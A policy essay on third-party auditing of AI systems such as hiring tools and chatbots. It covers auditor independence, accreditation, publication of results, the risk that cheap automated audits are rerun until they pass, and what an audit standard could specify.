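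The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. That argument is much weaker for hiring tools, which thousands of employers may use. New York's experience also shows that a public body can be lax even when the companies it oversees don't pay it.

As a compromise, a regulator could choose the auditor and make the company pay, so that the company couldn't dismiss an auditor for finding fault. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well and a way to replace auditors who miss obvious problems.

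### Accreditation and publication

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. Another auditor argues, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

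Both have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter entry rules would protect established firms from competition. But the argument about undercutting is still good. A customer who sees two favourable reports can't easily tell whether each auditor spent three months or three days on the work, so without minimum standards the cheaper firm will tend to win.

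Accreditation may exclude the people who find the most important faults. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no licence to test facial analysis software. California's ban on unregistered auditors might deter similar work, depending on how regulators define an audit, so the state should make clear that the ban doesn't cover unpaid research. Accreditation also can't make up for a weak standard. The body that wrote the ASB 018 standard followed national rules on openness, balance and consensus, yet an accredited laboratory could meet the standard without testing its analysts.

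Publication involves a similar trade-off. Publishing everything could expose security flaws or invite lawsuits, and Local Law 144 suggests that companies facing that risk may publish nothing. Publishing only a verdict makes a narrow audit look like a broad one. The regulator could reasonably get the full report, while the public gets the scope, methods, main results and exclusions. Employers that claim an exemption should also have to file a declaration, so that a missing audit no longer has three possible explanations.

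### Does automation make approval too cheap?

The best argument for automated audits is that they can be repeated. Because Raji and Buolamwini had the original photographs, they could run five products on them to test whether companies had improved. Petri's full set of tests takes a few hours. A new certification for AI agents, AIUC-1, includes technical retesting every quarter, according to Desai. If audits are cheap, regulators can also check small companies and obscure products that no one would pay a team to examine.

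The best argument against automated audits is that they also make approval easier to get. Suppose a faulty system has a 20% chance of passing an automated audit because the test cases vary from run to run. If the company can run the audit privately five times and publish only the best result, its chance of having a pass to show rises to 67%. This is hard to do with a human audit that takes six months. Employers' apparent reluctance to publish bad results in New York suggests that some companies would be tempted to try it.

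Automation can also reproduce a rule's faults more efficiently. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that runs the tests in Local Law 144. They work for Eticas.ai, which built the tool, but they report problems with the law's requirements, including its metrics, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data. For example, a program that correctly calculates the share of each group that scores above the median will still miss an imbalance among the top 20 applicants.

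Which effect is larger probably depends on who controls the audit runs. If the company chooses when to test and what to report, low-cost audits will mostly produce certificates that prove little. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the auditor to register each audit before it starts and to report every result, including those from abandoned runs. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people, and cites the New York law as one that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

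### What a standard can settle

ASB 018 left too much unspecified, and much of an automated audit is easier to specify than a DNA laboratory's work. The numbers below are examples of what a standard might require.

| Part of the audit | What a standard could fix | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | At least 770 cases per group, drawn from recent applicants, with some kept secret and replaced each year | Which groups and harms to include |
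| Judge model | Error rates for each group, measured on a random sample that people have labelled | What counts as a harmful or unfair answer |
| Repeat audits | A rerun after every new version, and at least every quarter | Whether a new use of the system needs a new kind of test |
| System boundary | Tests that include the staff who use the software | Whether the test conditions are close enough to real use |
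| Pass mark | A maximum gap and a maximum margin of error | How large a gap is acceptable, and what could justify one |

Setting a rule for generating test cases is safer than using a fixed set of cases, because a company that knows the exact cases can tune its software to them. Keeping the cases secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the auditor's work, so a second auditor should be able to see them.

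Audit standards should limit a judge model's error rate as well as require auditors to disclose it. Suppose a model that scores a chatbot's answers misses 10% of the harmful ones in English and 40% in Hindi. If 5% of answers are harmful in both languages, and the judge raises no false alarms, it will flag 4.5% of answers in English and 3% in Hindi. The chatbot would look safer in Hindi only because the judge misses more harmful answers in that language. A standard could require the auditor to correct both figures, or to withhold any conclusion about a language in which the judge misses more than a set share of harmful answers.

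The judgements in the last column are too important to leave to the auditee or to whoever writes the software. Jin and colleagues suggest involving people beyond a standard's intended users, because those users tend to ask for flexibility. That could mean including defence lawyers as well as laboratories for DNA software, or job applicants for a hiring tool.

A standard can also specify what happens after a system fails an audit. It could give the company 60 days to correct the fault, then have the auditor rerun the failed tests on new cases and send the regulator both sets of results. Someone would still have to decide whether the company may keep using the system in the meantime. Pausing a tool that ranks job applicants might mean a few weeks of reading applications by hand. But if hospitals use the software to choose patients for extra care, switching it off could also do harm, and the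 auditor's figures won't show whether that risk is greater than the risk of leaving it on.
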